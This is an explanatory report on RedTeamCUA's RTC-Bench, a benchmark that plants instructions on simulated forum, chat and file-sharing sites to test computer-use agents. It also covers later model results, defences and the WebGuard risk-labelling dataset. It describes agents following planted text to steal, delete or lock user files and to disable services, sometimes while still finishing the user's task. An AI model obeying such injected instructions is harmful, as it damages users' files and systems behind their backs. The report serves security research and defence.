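The agent works on a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. Its browser opens private copies of three websites: a forum like Reddit, a chat service like Slack and a file-sharing site like Google Drive. The researchers can plant text on any of these sites automatically and return the machine to a saved state after each run.

RTC-Bench, the benchmark that runs in this environment, has nine user goals. In each, the user wants the agent to find instructions online and follow them, for example to install a program or download a dataset. Of the 24 attacker goals, five involve sending the user's files to the attacker, 14 involve deleting, altering or locking files, and five involve slowing the computer down or stopping one of its services. Pairing every user goal with every attacker goal gives 216 scenarios. Each scenario has four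 variants, for a total of 864 cases, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the planted text can describe the harmful step in ordinary language or in code.

The attacker doesn't know what the user asked for, but can guess what someone reading a given page is likely to want, and presents the harmful step as part of that task. RTC-Bench covers only cases in which this guess is right, so it measures how agents respond to well-targeted attacks, not how often they would encounter them. Many of the goals also require the attacker to name a file that exists on the user's computer. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that some of the targets are standard system files and that a single lucky guess could do lasting harm.

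### Attempted harm, completed harm and the counting rule

In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the malicious text. An agent that never reaches that page appears safe even if it is vulnerable, so most of the tests start with the agent already there.

For the same reason, the team measured attempts separately from completed harm. A script checks the computer afterwards for completed harm, such as a deleted file, while GPT-4o reads the record of the run and judges whether the agent attempted any. The script is more reliable. Liao and colleagues themselves criticise another benchmark for using a language model to judge success, because planted text can mislead the judge as well as the agent.

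They ran each case three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. If every run had an independent 20% chance of success, the reported rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 48.8%

The paper also gives the share of cases in which the attack worked at least twice and the share in which it worked all three times. The last column below shows the average success rate of a single run, which is the sum of the three shares divided by three.

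| Agent | Attempted at least once | Completed at least once | Completed, average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% | 32% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% | 18% |
| Operator | 14.1% | 7.6% | 3% |

For most agents, repeated runs of the same case strongly tended to have the same result. If every case had the same 32% chance of success against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counting rule would have produced about 69%, not 42.9%. Some cases must have worked almost every time and others almost never. By contrast, cases that succeeded against OpenAI's agent Operator mostly did so in only one run, and just 0.1% of all cases succeeded in all three. The counting rule more than doubles Operator's rate but raises GPT-4o's by only about a fifth, so it understates how much safer Operator was.

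Operator's low attack success rate depends on an attentive user. Operator pauses for the user's approval before important actions and when it detects a possible attack. The team counted an attack as blocked if Operator flagged a possible attack at any point or requested approval during the harmful step. When they simulated a user who approves everything, the success rate rose from 7.6% to 30.9%.

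The gap between attempts and completed harm was widest for data theft. On the forum, GPT-4o tried to pass on the user's files in 88% of cases and never succeeded. No agent succeeded on the file-sharing site either. Data theft was easier in the chat service, where sending someone a message is normal, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded there in 27% of cases. The agents had only ten steps per run, which may have kept some of them from completing a longer attack.

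The success of attacks also depended on how people used the agent. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 47.5% of cases when requests were vague and 38.5% when they were detailed. When the user asked the agent only to find the instructions and report back, the rate was zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.5% for Operator, but still 37% for GPT-4o. This is a much safer way to use an agent, but the user then has to carry out the instructions and spot any harmful step in them.

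### Whether more capable agents are more dangerous

Liao and colleagues then tested whole tasks, in which the agent starts from the beginning and has to find the page itself. They used the 50 cases where attacks had succeeded most often in the earlier tests. The abstract on the paper's ICLR page reports attack success rates of up to 50% in this setting. A later version of the paper adds newer Claude models, one of which had an attack success rate of 83%.

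| Claude model | Never reached the text | Ignored it | Tried and failed | Recognised the attack | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The team concludes that better agents can be more dangerous unless their defences also improve. The table supports this quite well for Opus 4.5. Among the runs that reached the malicious text, 3.7 Sonnet tried to obey it in 32 of 35 and Opus 4.5 in 39 of 44, so the two models were about equally easy to fool. But Opus 4.5 was much better at finding the page and completing the attack.

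Small samples are unlikely to explain the whole rise. With 46 cases, the 95% range for Opus 4.5 is about 69% to 91%, compared with about 37% to 63% for a result of 25 in 50. Even if all four missing cases had failed, the rate for Opus 4.5 would be 76%. The choice of cases doesn't explain the rise either, because the team picked them partly because they had worked on 3.7 Sonnet, which should make the older model look worse by comparison.

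The choice of cases makes the absolute rates a poor guide to ordinary use. When 3.7 Sonnet started on the right page, attacks succeeded on all 50 of these cases, compared with 42.9% of the full benchmark. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the benchmark's original text on Opus 4.6 in 50 randomly chosen forum cases, and the attacks succeeded in 16%. They also required the agent to finish the user's task, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference from 50%.

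Opus 4.6 also shows that risk does not simply rise with capability. It was the most capable agent of the group and reached the text every time, yet it recognised the attack in half the cases. Capability determines how much harm a fooled agent can do, but developers can separately make the agent harder to fool.

When the team tested Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on whole tasks, the agent also finished the user's task whenever the attack succeeded. The user would have got the result they asked for, so they might have had no reason to check for damage.

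### Results on later models

Agent developers have started to report results on the benchmark. *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026), by the Qwen Team and XLang Lab, gives the following results for their agent, the general model it improves on, and two competitors.

| Model | User's task completed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 15.6% |
| Qwen-CUA | 74.0% | 16.4% |
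| Qwen3.7 | 70.5% | 36.6% |

Here the models that completed the most tasks were also the hardest to attack. But the averages conceal weaknesses on particular sites. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 37% of the time on the file-sharing site and only 4% of the time in the chat service. The Qwen Team warns that the chat results may make the models look safer than they are, because an agent that can't carry out a task there may also fail to carry out the attack. The models completed between 29% and 48% of the users' tasks in the chat service, compared with at least 89% on the other two sites.

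A good score on the benchmark also shows resistance mainly to one style of attack, which has been public since 2025. Xiong and colleagues found that the benchmark's fixed text succeeded in 4% of cases with Opus 4.8 and none with Gemini 3.5 Flash. An automated attacker that learned from its failures, with up to ten tries per case, succeeded in 24% of cases with Opus and 28% with Gemini. The extra tries explain only part of this increase, since ten tries without that learning succeeded in 10% of cases with Opus and 8% with Gemini.

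In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) found a similar difference between kinds of work. Hand-written approximations of published attacks, including RedTeamCUA's, failed in all 140 attempts on browser agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But in a test of coding agents running the same models, up to 100% of attacks succeeded. Saban concludes that developers have strengthened their models most in the areas where researchers have attacked them most. RedTeamCUA's agents read a web page and then often type commands into the computer, so it is unclear which result applies better to them.

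Other researchers also use parts of the benchmark to compare methods of attack. *Conartist* (2026), for example, takes 24 of its forum cases.

### How added defences fared

Liao and colleagues tested four extra defences on the same 50 high-risk cases. Of the two that look for planted instructions, a small text classifier from Meta's LlamaFirewall flagged none of the pages, and PromptArmor, which uses a language model, flagged at most 30%. Adding a warning to the agent's standing instructions cut the attacks' success rate by nearly half, but left it near 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Operator with a user who approves everything. Warnings had made almost no difference against EIA, probably because a harmful command is easier to recognise than a form field with a misleading label.

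The fourth defence was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in the material it reads. It still attempted 52% of the attacks and completed 32%, and it completed only 68% of the users' tasks. The four defences were tested on the cases where attacks had worked best, so they might do better on the full benchmark.

Putting the protection outside the model is a more promising approach. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) splits the work between two models. One plans and acts, but the system covers everything on its screen that an outsider could have written. The other reads the covered text but can't act. If the first model needs something from the covered text, such as the name of a program to install, the system checks it against an independent source before passing it on. On an adapted version of RTC-Bench, no attack succeeded and the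 agent completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for an earlier design of the same type.

This defence assumes RedTeamCUA's narrower threat model. The user must list trusted websites and contacts in advance, and the system then trusts whatever each site's operator controls. Seip and colleagues exclude attacks that compromise a trusted site, so their guarantee does not cover an attack like EIA.

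*Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) argues that a simpler measure, asking the user to confirm, would stop most of RedTeamCUA's attacks. Operator's results support this if the user pays attention, but people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading. The paper also objects that deleting files or disabling a computer gains the attacker nothing. This is fair for some of the 24 goals, but five involve stealing data, three involve locking the user's files with a password, which could let the attacker demand a ransom, and one could give the attacker remote access.

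### WebGuard

An agent that asks for confirmation only before risky actions needs a guardrail to identify them. *WebGuard* (2025) presents a dataset for training and testing such guardrails. Boyuan Zheng led the work, and Liao was the second of 11 authors, some of whom were from Scale AI and the University of California, Berkeley.

Trained annotators explored 193 real websites and labelled 4,939 actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk. A safe action has no lasting effect, such as following a link. A low-risk action has minor, reversible effects, such as adding something to a shopping cart. A high-risk action is hard to undo or affects other people, money or legal obligations, such as sending an email or deleting an account. Before the agent acts, the guardrail predicts the action's risk level. If the level is above the user's threshold, the agent pauses and the user can approve, reject or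 change the action.

Language models did this badly without special training. The best, GPT-4o, put 57.5% of actions in the right category. Models that reason at length before answering were somewhat more accurate overall, but they tended to miss more high-risk actions. Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,982 of the labelled actions. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it caught rose from 20% to 76%.

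That still lets through almost one high-risk action in four. The model caught only 67% on kinds of website that were absent from the training data. It also raised false alarms, such as treating a "Checkout" button as a purchase when the button only opened the next page. Zheng and colleagues say their guardrail is not reliable enough for important decisions, which require one that is almost perfect.

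WebGuard also leaves out deliberate attacks, so its results don't show that it would stop the ones in Liao's other papers. It could even miss the attack in EIA, because it counts typing text without submitting it as safe, and in EIA typing alone was enough to leak the data. The dataset covers only websites, so it has no examples of the damage to a computer's files and services that RedTeamCUA measures.

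### Funding

RedTeamCUA's acknowledgements list a safety award from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, alongside grants from the US National Science Foundation and others. Schmidt Sciences describes the funded project, which Sun leads, as work on testing and securing computer-use agents. It cites AmpleGCG and EIA, both with Liao as first author, as the project's foundation, so these papers helped make the case for the funding. Jones was the lead student writer of the 2024 grant proposal.
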